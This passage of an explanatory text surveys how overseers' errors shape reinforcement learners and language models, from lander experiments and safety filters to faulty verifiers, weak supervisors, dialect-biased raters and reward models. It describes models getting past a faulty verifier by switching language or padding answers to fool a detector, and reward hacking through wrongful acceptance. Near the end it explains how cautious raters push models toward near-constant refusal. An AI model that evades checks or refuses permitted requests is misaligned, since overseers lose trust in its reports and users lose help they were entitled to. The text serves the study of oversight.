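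When ω is very small, the learner prioritizes avoiding stops and uses the prior to choose among the remaining policies. This tie-break works like a hidden reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability under the prior, plus a bonus for keeping some randomness. An action that the prior takes half the time gets a penalty of about 0.7, and one that it takes once in a thousand times gets a penalty of about 6.9. If the prior usually heads for the landing area, hovering gets a large penalty. RLIF corresponds to a prior that gives every action the same probability, so all actions get the same penalty and the tie-break contains no information about landing.

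With an overseer who made no mistakes, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of flights and RLIF in 66%. When the stop came 32 steps after the fault, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. A late stop penalises whatever the learner is doing by then, which may be good flying, so the delay partly tests how each method handles misplaced blame.

RIFT can pass on only the information in its prior. The researchers trained a policy on the stop signal alone to use as a prior, and it landed nearly half the time. Fine-tuning this policy with RIFT hardly changed its success rate.

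### Random false stops

Now suppose that the overseer stops acceptable flying at random, with probability p on each step, and misses a fraction m of the steps she should stop. If φ is 1 where a stop is justified and 0 elsewhere, the chance of a stop becomes

```
p + (1 − p − m) · φ
```

Justified stops now stand out less, but as long as p + m is below 1, the ranking stays the same, as it did with the evenly spread false alarms in the RLIF experiments. (This ignores the small gain the learner gets from finishing a flight early, since a finished flight gets no more false stops.) In theory, then, random mistakes of either kind only weaken the signal.

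The two kinds differed greatly when training data was limited. The table gives the success rates that Pronovost and colleagues measured on Lunar Lander.

| Error rate | RIFT, false stops (share of flights) | RLIF, false stops (share of flights) | RIFT, misses (chance per step) | RLIF, misses (chance per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
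| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The units differ between the two kinds of error. A miss rate is a chance per step. The rate for false stops is the chance that at least one interrupts a flight of normal length, because even a tiny chance per step adds up. For a flight of T steps,

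```
share of flights with a false stop = 1 − (1 − p)^T
```

If T = 300, for example, a false stop in 60% of flights corresponds to p of about 0.3%, in 95% of flights to 1%, and in 99% to 1.5%. An overseer with the 5% false-alarm rate of the earlier examples would stop almost every flight, after 20 steps on average. On these figures, a 1.5% chance per step of a false stop harmed RIFT more than a 99% chance per step of a miss.

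After a miss, the flight continues, so the learner sees what comes next and the overseer has more chances to stop it if the bad flying continues. A false stop ends the flight, so the learner also loses every later state. When 99% of flights contain a false stop, half of them end within the first 15% of their normal length and only one in a hundred reaches the ground, whatever T is. The learner then gets plenty of practice at the start of a flight and almost none at landing. In the original RLIF experiments, false alarms on 5% of acceptable steps may have done so little damage because the overseer drove for a few steps and then handed back control, which let the attempt continue.

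RLIF's results show no clear trend as the rate of false stops rises. Their 95% confidence intervals are as wide as ±0.24, which is consistent with RLIF settling on different stop-avoiding policies in different runs. Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT as significantly better than RLIF even at extreme rates of false stops. This is true when up to 98% of flights have false stops, but at 99% the two methods are indistinguishable.

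RIFT withstood these errors partly because they fell evenly on all acceptable flying. If the false stops all fall on one option, a good prior doesn't protect a learner that puts avoiding stops first. At the junction, suppose the prior takes the fast route nine times in ten, and the overseer still stops 20% of fast trips and no slow ones. With those stops as its only reward, RIFT takes the fast route with odds of 9 · e^(−0.2/ω) to 1. The robot prefers the slow route once ω is below about 0.09, and its probability of taking the fast one approaches zero as ω does.

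### Stops that overlap with good flying

Pronovost and colleagues also tested stops that depended on how fast the lander was moving vertically. They plotted the expert's flights and drew three versions of a forbidden zone. The expert never entered the first zone, while the second covered part of the expert's usual flying and the third covered all of it. By the expert's standard, stops in these overlapping areas were false alarms.

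RLIF again avoided the ground. RIFT landed, but it approached the landing area more slowly than the expert or the prior ever had. If a first attempt failed, it sometimes circled back and tried again, which neither the expert nor the prior had done.

The speed-related stops produced the closest thing to learned caution in these experiments. The learner could avoid them by slowing down, and it still flew slowly when the researchers tested it without the overseer. The random false stops gave it no reason to adopt a particular habit, because no change in flying style would have prevented them. The game counts a slow landing as a success, but flying slowly could cause failures in a task with a deadline. Slowing down also worked only because the forbidden zone left a slow path to the ground. If the zone had covered every path, the learner could have avoided stops only by not landing.

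### When a stop counts as the end of the task

A learner can become cautious even if nobody penalises it for being stopped. To judge an action, many algorithms add the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state, V(next). When a stop cuts the attempt short, the engineers have to decide whether to keep the second part:

```
termination:  target = − stop
truncation:   target = − stop + γ · V(next)
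```

A stop recorded as a termination counts as the natural end of the episode, with no further reward to earn. If the stop is recorded as a truncation, it counts only as an interruption in the recording, and the algorithm uses the learner's own estimate of the reward that would have followed.

Suppose the overseer at the junction ends some fast trips just after the robot has turned onto the fast road, and the company sets no penalty. Under termination, the fast route is worth 10 × (1 − f), where f is the share of fast trips she ends. If she ends more than 30% of them, the fast route is worth less than the slow route's 7, and the robot switches to the slow route. Under truncation, an interrupted trip is assigned the value of being on the fast road, which the robot estimates from the trips it completed. This estimate stays at 10 however often she interrupts, as long as the robot completes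 enough trips.

Pronovost and colleagues ran this test on the lander with the penalty for stops set to zero. The reward gave the policy no reason to change, so it should have stayed close to the prior. But when stops were coded as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore codes stops as truncations. The hidden penalty from termination grows with the reward the learner expected to earn after the stop, so false stops early in a valuable task do the most damage. If every step instead carries a negative reward, as when a company penalizes its robot for taking time, termination makes being stopped attractive.

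Some researchers use termination as a safety measure. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one comparison policy learned from attempts that ended at the first safety violation, with no other penalty. According to the paper, this implicitly encourages safe behaviour, because the learner loses all the reward it could have earned later. The policy violated the constraints less as training went on. But an overseer who kept ending acceptable behaviour by mistake would discourage it in the same way. Termination can also prevent learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found that ending a simulated drone's flights at the first violation kept training from converging when nothing screened the drone's actions.

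### What a filter keeps the learner from trying

A *safety filter* is a program that checks every action a learner proposes and replaces the ones it judges unsafe. Unlike an emergency stop, it lets the attempt continue, so the learner still sees later states, but it never sees the result of the blocked action. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn that filtering can restrict a humanoid robot's exploration so much that the robot fails to discover new or efficient ways of moving.

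Oh and colleagues set out to show that this loss is avoidable. They define a perfect filter as one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action is safe here if the system can still avoid breaking the safety rule forever afterwards. The filter becomes part of the learner's environment, and any standard algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one. They prove that the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. This holds because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe.

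They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling fast inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely within a fixed time. Over five runs per task, the filtered policies had no violations in training, and their final scores matched or beat those of the unfiltered policies. On the circling task, the filtered learner also improved faster, probably because it spent less time driving into the wall. Such a filter can block safe actions from which the car would need longer to stop, but evidently these were too few or too unimportant to lower the scores.

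The second condition rules out false alarms by definition, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. If a filter replaces "fast" with "slow" on every trip, the best policy under the filter earns 7, and further training cannot reveal the other 3. A false alarm does more harm when the blocked behaviour was better. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives its filter extra training on situations that lead to high rewards, where an overly conservative filter would do the most harm to later learning.

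Saunders and colleagues faced this trade-off in their 2017 Atari experiments. They raised their classifier's blocking threshold until the learner could master the game, which implies that too many false blocks can prevent learning. Blocking appeared to do no harm at the final settings, where blocked learners improved faster and scored much better than learners that received penalties without blocks.

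### Taking the overseer away

A protected learner might also come to depend on the protection. Saunders and colleagues saw a hint of this in Pong, where a catastrophe meant letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen. The classifier blocked every such move, and the learner received a large penalty for each attempt. Even after mastering the game, it still attempted the move about once every hundred episodes.

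To find out why, the researchers varied whether the learner picked actions at random according to its probabilities or always took the most probable one, and whether it kept learning.

| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, so random choice alone does not explain them. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network that trains mostly on safe play gradually overwrites what it learned from earlier penalties. During training, the probability of the forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 0.3. Forgetting could also gradually erase habits learned from false alarms if the false alarms ceased, but Saunders and colleagues left the classifier in place permanently, so they did not test this.

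Other researchers have removed the protection and measured the effect. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight within limits slightly smaller than the figure, so a filter had to intervene to keep them inside. Some drones trained with the filter and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, while others trained without it. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point to reach a goal between obstacles, then tested it on 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the drones' scores out of 250 and the point's success rate.

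| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, no filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |
| Point, no filter or penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Point, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Point, penalty only | – | 91.9% |
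| Point, filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

In both studies, learners depended heavily on the filter when they were penalised lightly or not at all for being corrected. Without its filter, the lightly penalised drone could hardly follow the path. The point that had trained with only a filter did worse without it than one that had never had any protection. Heavier penalties prevented most of the loss, but not reliably. At a weight of 10, the drone's average score held up, but its scores varied widely. Every drone broke the limits once the filter was gone, though the heavily penalised ones did so less often.

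The likely mechanism is that the wrong action gets the credit. The drone's learning algorithm has to record the action the policy proposed with the result of the action the filter allowed, so a proposal to fly through the boundary earns the reward for a smooth turn inside it. The filtered policy also never hits an obstacle, so it has no experience of the consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises training the value estimate on the executed action instead. The dangerous proposal then no longer looks good but, as with Q-learning, a block without a penalty doesn't count against it. The textbook also warns that a policy filtered in training may still rely on the filter.

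A decline in corrections during training is weaker evidence that a learner can manage without its filter than a test with the filter removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learner that steered a drifting car needed heavy correction at first and much less later. It had evidently learned a good deal about safe driving, but this doesn't establish how it would drive without the filter. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a shield, a close relative of the filter, may be discarded once the learner has found an optimal policy. The drone and the point show why that is risky: a policy can be optimal with the filter in place because the filter repairs its mistakes. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers only policies that keep the same filter.

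Neither removal test added false alarms on purpose, so we can only infer how they affect a learner that has lost its filter. Penalising corrections teaches a learner to stay inside the filter's boundary unaided, and the penalty is the same whether or not a correction was needed. If the boundary is too tight, the learner's own policy will presumably become too cautious as well. Penalties meant to reduce dependence on the filter would then make the effects of false alarms last longer. The slower landings under RIFT fit this pattern, since the learner was penalised for each stop and kept its distance from the forbidden speeds when nobody was enforcing them.

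Robotics researchers have recently tended to keep the filter on and let the learner adapt to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical, because the learner finds strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a task policy through a learned filter without adding a safety penalty to its reward. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, the policy and filter together reached a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% of the reward of an unfiltered policy. A filter can stay in place indefinitely, whereas a safety driver is usually there only until the company trusts the car. But a permanent filter also keeps making false alarms, so any good behaviour it wrongly blocked in training stays blocked in deployment.

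## Random errors and consistent misconceptions

In the lander experiments, random false stops didn't push the learner towards any particular way of flying, while stops tied to speed left it flying slowly. The same difference appears when a language model practises on problems and a verifier marks its answers. Researchers can study the effect closely in this setting because they can set the verifier's error rates exactly, then grade the trained model with a checker that makes no mistakes.

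### Why the direction of learning depends on J

Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 to each answer she approves and 0 to each answer she rejects. If she approves acceptable answers with probability a and unacceptable ones with probability b, acceptable answers earn a on average and unacceptable ones earn b. The gap between them is *Youden's index*, written J (unrelated to the J that stood for cost in the DAgger guarantee):

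```
J = a − b = 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate
```

A perfect overseer has a J of 1, one who tosses a coin has a J of 0, and one who approves unacceptable answers more often than acceptable ones has a negative J. For random errors, J is the factor 1 − p − m from the lander experiments. As long as J is above zero, acceptable answers still earn more on average than unacceptable ones, and the learner only needs more practice.

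An overseer who catches 95% of harmful actions and stops 5% of acceptable ones has a J of 0.9 (0.95 minus 0.05). Wixted's participants A and B are equally good at telling old faces from new ones, but A has a J of 0.68 and B, who says yes more readily, has a J of 0.48. If her errors were random, an overseer who intervened as readily as B says yes would therefore slow a learner down without misdirecting it.

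Most of the studies below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) to train language models. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and the verifier scores them. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier approves three of eight answers, each approved answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If it approves all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

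Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this process. They show that the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and there is only one kind of correct and one kind of wrong answer, then

```
dp/dt = − η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²
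```

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. Halving J roughly doubles the training needed. The formula also implies that the model makes no progress on a prompt it never solves, however good the verifier is.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, which compare its output with the expected output, and then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

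| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. When J was slightly negative, the model lost nearly all its initial ability.

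Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to sum up their theory that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Their runs were too short to test where the models end up, since those with noisy verifiers were still behind when training stopped. The theory also predicts that random errors do affect the final result when trainers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Many trainers do this, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as RIFT. The model then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and a lower J permanently lowers its accuracy.

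At a J of 0.3, false alarms did less damage than wrongful acceptance. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but under their own formula those errors disappear faster with the verifier that makes no false alarms. The difference more likely arises early in training. When a model solves only 12.8% of problems, a verifier that never accepts a wrong program approves very few programs, so each approval stands out in its group. With groups of eight, the expected push towards correct programs is about 25% stronger than under a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong ones.

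### The same error rate on one topic

Suppose an overseer approves 70% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones, which gives a J of 0.6. If her errors are random, the model should improve on every topic, but more slowly than with a perfect overseer.

Now suppose all her false alarms are about household chemicals, which make up 30% of cases. She rejects 30% of all acceptable answers, so she must be rejecting every acceptable answer about chemicals. She still approves 10% of the unacceptable ones.

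| Topic | Share of cases | Acceptable answers approved | Unacceptable answers approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 30% | 0% | 10% | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 70% | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| All | 100% | 70% | 10% | 0.6 |

When the model writes four acceptable and four unacceptable answers to a question about chemicals, the overseer rejects the four acceptable ones. About two times in three she also rejects the other four, so the model learns nothing. The rest of the time, only unacceptable answers have a positive advantage, so whatever the model learns from her about chemicals is wrong. It learns nearly everything else faster than it would from an overseer with random errors. An auditor who measured only average error rates could not tell the two overseers apart.

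A complete reversal requires very concentrated errors. With a miss rate of 10%, J on a topic becomes negative only when the overseer rejects more than 90% of the acceptable answers. If she spread the same false alarms over half of all cases, she would reject 60% of the acceptable answers there, J would be 0.3, and the model would still learn in the right direction. A reversal is easier if she is also careless about unacceptable answers. If she approved 40% of them on a topic, a false-alarm rate above 60% would be enough.

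False alarms can also shape a policy when J is positive everywhere. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two correct ways, and the verifier always approves one but approves the other only half the time. The model still learns to answer correctly, but it drops the second method because the first is rewarded twice as often. An accuracy test would not reveal the loss. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that under GRPO the most common correct method tends to displace the others even with a perfect verifier, so a modest early difference in approval could determine which method the model keeps.

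### Rejections that a learner can avoid

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a verifier without these errors, the models improved from about 20% of answers correct to roughly 90%.

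One faulty verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX symbol, the one that opens a displayed formula. Another rejected correct answers that lacked it. For comparison, two more verifiers rejected correct answers at random, one at a rate of 20% and the other at 50%. The researchers trained the models for at most 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new problems.

| Correct answers rejected in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
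|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| 20%, at random | 85% | 89% |
| 50%, at random | 84% | 80% |
| Those with the formula symbol | 85% | 93% |
| Those without the formula symbol | 85% | 85% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that both random and systematic false alarms mainly delay training. The Qwen results fit this conclusion well, but OLMo finished 14 points short under the heavier random errors, and it is unknown whether more training would have closed the gap.

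OLMo lost far less accuracy when the verifier rejected every answer with the formula symbol than when it rejected half of all correct answers at random. A model can avoid the first kind of error by no longer using the symbol, after which the verifier raises no more false alarms and J returns to 1. Random errors continue whatever the model does. Systematic false alarms can therefore reduce accuracy less than random ones, but they also change the model's behaviour.

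The most extreme verifier rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. At first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the detector by inserting repetitive English words into its answers. Both models then got better at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the formatting rules.

An English-speaking user would notice the change of language, although an arithmetic score doesn't measure it. The change might also outlast the faulty verifier, though the researchers did not test whether it would. If engineers later installed a verifier that accepted both languages, correct answers in Chinese and English would earn the same reward, so the reward would not push Qwen back to English. By the same reasoning, a model merely slowed by random errors would catch up once the errors stopped.

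A model can learn avoidance only if it can find an alternative that the verifier will accept. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in some field, training in that field can at best leave the model unchanged. The overseer in the chemicals example does worse, because she also approves some unacceptable answers. Wrongly accepting an answer is generally more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because a model can learn to trigger wrongful acceptance and collect rewards without doing the task.

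The results held with two other training algorithms, across repeated runs, and on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic and from errors with a simple trigger. A misconception about subject matter would probably be harder for a model to work around than a rule about formatting.

### How often real verifiers reject correct answers

The usual verifier for mathematics is a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs of this kind on four collections of training problems. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, one program rejected 53% of correct answers.

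The problem was worse for stronger models because they solve harder problems, whose answers are often long or come in several equivalent forms. With these verifiers, a learner's progress can therefore raise the false-alarm rate itself, whereas in the Pong example it raised only the share of interventions that were false.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, so it isn't comparable with the 14% that Huang and colleagues found, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. A verifier that rejected 14% of correct answers and every wrong one would produce the 38.5% figure if the model answered about 82% of questions correctly. The most common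 causes of mistaken rejections were words in the answer, formatting, and differences of notation such as an interval written as an inequality.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection was a false alarm. Four verifier set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the set-ups were the same program with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With the program's default settings, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. Another set-up never wrongly rejected an answer it could process, but it crashed on about 13% of answers. If a training program gives a crash a reward of zero, the effect on the model is the same as a false alarm.

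These percentages suggest that many false alarms are systematic and easy to avoid, but they are not estimates of error rates in training, because real models add stray full stops less often than Xin did. A model can learn to leave out a full stop with almost no downside, much as OLMo dropped the formula symbol. It has fewer ways to avoid a false alarm when the correct answer has to contain the words that trigger it.

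Xu and colleagues also measured how these errors interfere with training. In one example from early in training, the verifier marked every answer wrong for half of the prompts, while the language models that rechecked its verdicts did so for 35%. On the 15% of prompts that made up the difference, the model had solved the problem at least once but could not learn from it under GRPO, because all its answers received the same score. These were mostly difficult problems, on which a rare success is especially valuable.

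Their remedy was to have a small language model recheck each rejected answer. This raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. The first model's gain came almost entirely from a test made up of answers that are hard to check, where it improved by 10 points. Its other scores rose or fell by about one point. The rule-based verifier also graded those other tests, so their scores may understate the improvement. But the researchers had picked training questions on which the verifier was known to reject correct answers, and rechecking would probably help less on an ordinary selection.

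Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit on ordinary training data. Adding a language model as a second checker raised the average score by 2.3 points, from 55.0 to 57.3, and by 3.6 points when they trained on general science. Longer training did not close the gap. With real verifiers, false alarms seem to lower accuracy by a few points as well as slow training, which is more harm than the theory of random errors predicts.

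### Why studies disagree about noisy rewards

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. In their main experiment, they flipped the test results for the whole group of answers to a prompt, with a set probability. The model's average score was 0.89 without errors. It stayed within one point of that when they flipped up to 20% of the groups of answers and within about two points at 30%, but it dropped substantially at 40% and above. A flip turns approvals into rejections and rejections into approvals, so J is 1 minus twice the flip rate, or 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%.

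These estimates are imprecise. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping whole groups is also a mild form of error. If all eight answers in a group are correct, flipping marks them all wrong, but every advantage stays at zero, so the error does no harm. If the verifier wrongly rejects just one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual answers, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

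*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines the effect of training on wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a dataset in which earlier researchers had replaced the references with the model's own mistakes. The earlier researchers had reported that such data did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong references alone gave scores 8 to 10% lower than training on correct ones. When only a tenth of the references were wrong, scores were about 1.5% lower.

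A wrong reference answer produces the same error each time the question comes up. The verifier rejects the correct answer and approves one wrong answer, so J on that question is negative. The model finds that wrong answer easily because it habitually makes the same mistake. During training, it received 149% more reward from the wrong references than from correct ones, while it explored less and wrote shorter solutions.

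Even so, the model did not collapse. It did slightly better on first attempts than before training, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. J describes each prompt separately, so it doesn't capture habits, such as correct formatting, that carry over from one prompt to another.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human mistakes. They checked 600 training examples in which people had translated questions into database queries, and they corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5 to 12% higher than the same models trained on the originals. In all these experiments, false alarms and wrongful acceptances occurred together, so the losses can't be attributed to false alarms alone.

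Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and traced most of the disagreement to the type of error. Studies that find models tolerate errors usually flip rewards at random, whereas the errors Zhu and Kang studied repeat and match the model's own tendencies. The training set-up also matters. In one study in the review, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained its models for a fixed time, with a penalty for leaving the original policy and without the usual limit on the size of each update. A short run with the limit restored recovered about six points. Even if errors only slow learning, scores will be lower if training stops early, and the penalty can make the loss permanent.

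The effect of random errors also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. Completely random rewards have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores by more than 20 points, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, and one explanation is that this model had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence for tolerance may not carry over to other families.

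### Imitating a weaker supervisor

Verifiers reward or reject a model's attempts. A model can also learn by imitating a supervisor's labels, and it may copy the mistakes in them.

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If her errors are random, most of her labels are right for every kind of question, so a student that learns the general pattern without memorising individual labels could become almost perfect. If she is instead always wrong on a recognisable 30% of questions, the student can't detect her errors from inconsistencies in her labels. A student that fits those labels perfectly is also right 70% of the time and shares each of her misconceptions.

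In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people who might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

```
(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)
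```

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and a student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the first student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's errors would recover none of it.

GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Students rarely recovered more than a fifth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, which suggests they relied partly on what they already knew. Yet on some tasks their true accuracy peaked early, then fell as they fitted the labels more closely. Burns and colleagues got better results on language tasks by rewarding students for keeping confident answers that contradicted the supervisor.

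Later work made the role of disagreement more exact. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a class of prediction problems with squared error that

```
student's error  ≤  supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor
```

The guaranteed improvement thus equals the amount by which the student fails to imitate its supervisor. The proof assumes that the student starts with a good internal representation of the problem. If the student has the same misconception as its supervisor, nothing leads it to disagree with the supervisor, so no improvement is guaranteed.

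Shared misconceptions may be common when one AI system supervises another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own, and that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Zhu and Kang's experiment is an extreme case, since the model learned from wrong references it had produced itself.

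### Raters who misread a dialect

Human raters can share a misconception too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that raters who had labelled collections of tweets for offensive or hateful language were more likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some words that sound rude to outsiders are ordinary or friendly in that dialect.

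The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels. On one collection, the classifier flagged 46% of the tweets in African American English that the raters had labelled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in language more typical of white users. The classifier had therefore learned a general association between the dialect and offence, beyond the raters' individual mistakes, and applied it to tweets they had judged correctly.

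Some of the raters' errors came from a wrong belief that was easy to correct. Raters were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its probable dialect or its author's likely race. Other errors may be harder to correct. A 2022 follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate text in the dialect as toxic. Adding more raters with the same outlook would make such labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

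The association was also hard to remove after the labels were collected. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* that training methods designed to make models ignore such cues had limited success, and that changing the suspect labels worked better.

A similar bias appears in *reward models*, programs that learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers and so oversee its training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often for texts in African American English than for those in mainstream white English. The models often gave the dialect lower scores, and scored mainstream replies higher even when users had written in the dialect. A language model trained on these scores could avoid the unwarranted low ones by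 no longer using the dialect, much as Qwen avoided English.

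## Cautious raters and refusing language models

A reward model can learn a rater's caution in the same way it learns her misreading of a dialect. Suppose the rater from the opening example compares two answers to the question about cleaning products. One lists the mixtures that produce poisonous gas, and the other is just a refusal. If she prefers the refusal, she has raised a false alarm about the useful answer, and her choice goes into the reward model's training data.

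### How a preference becomes a refusal

Reward models usually learn from pairs like this one. Training adjusts each answer's score, r, until the scores predict which answer raters choose:

```
P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))
```

If 70% of raters prefer the evasive answer, its score ends up 0.85 above that of the useful one. The language model then trains to earn high scores, normally with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If these are the only two answers it can give, it settles at

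```
odds of evading = original odds × e^(score gap / β)
```

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds by about 4,800. A model that originally evaded the question once in a hundred times now evades it 98 times. If only 45% of raters had preferred the evasive answer, the same formula would have made evasion rarer than before. A modest majority of cautious raters can therefore produce a model that almost always refuses, while the caution of a minority leaves hardly a trace.

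### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Two papers from 2022 describe this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., April 2022) reports that many of the company's earlier models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and that some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

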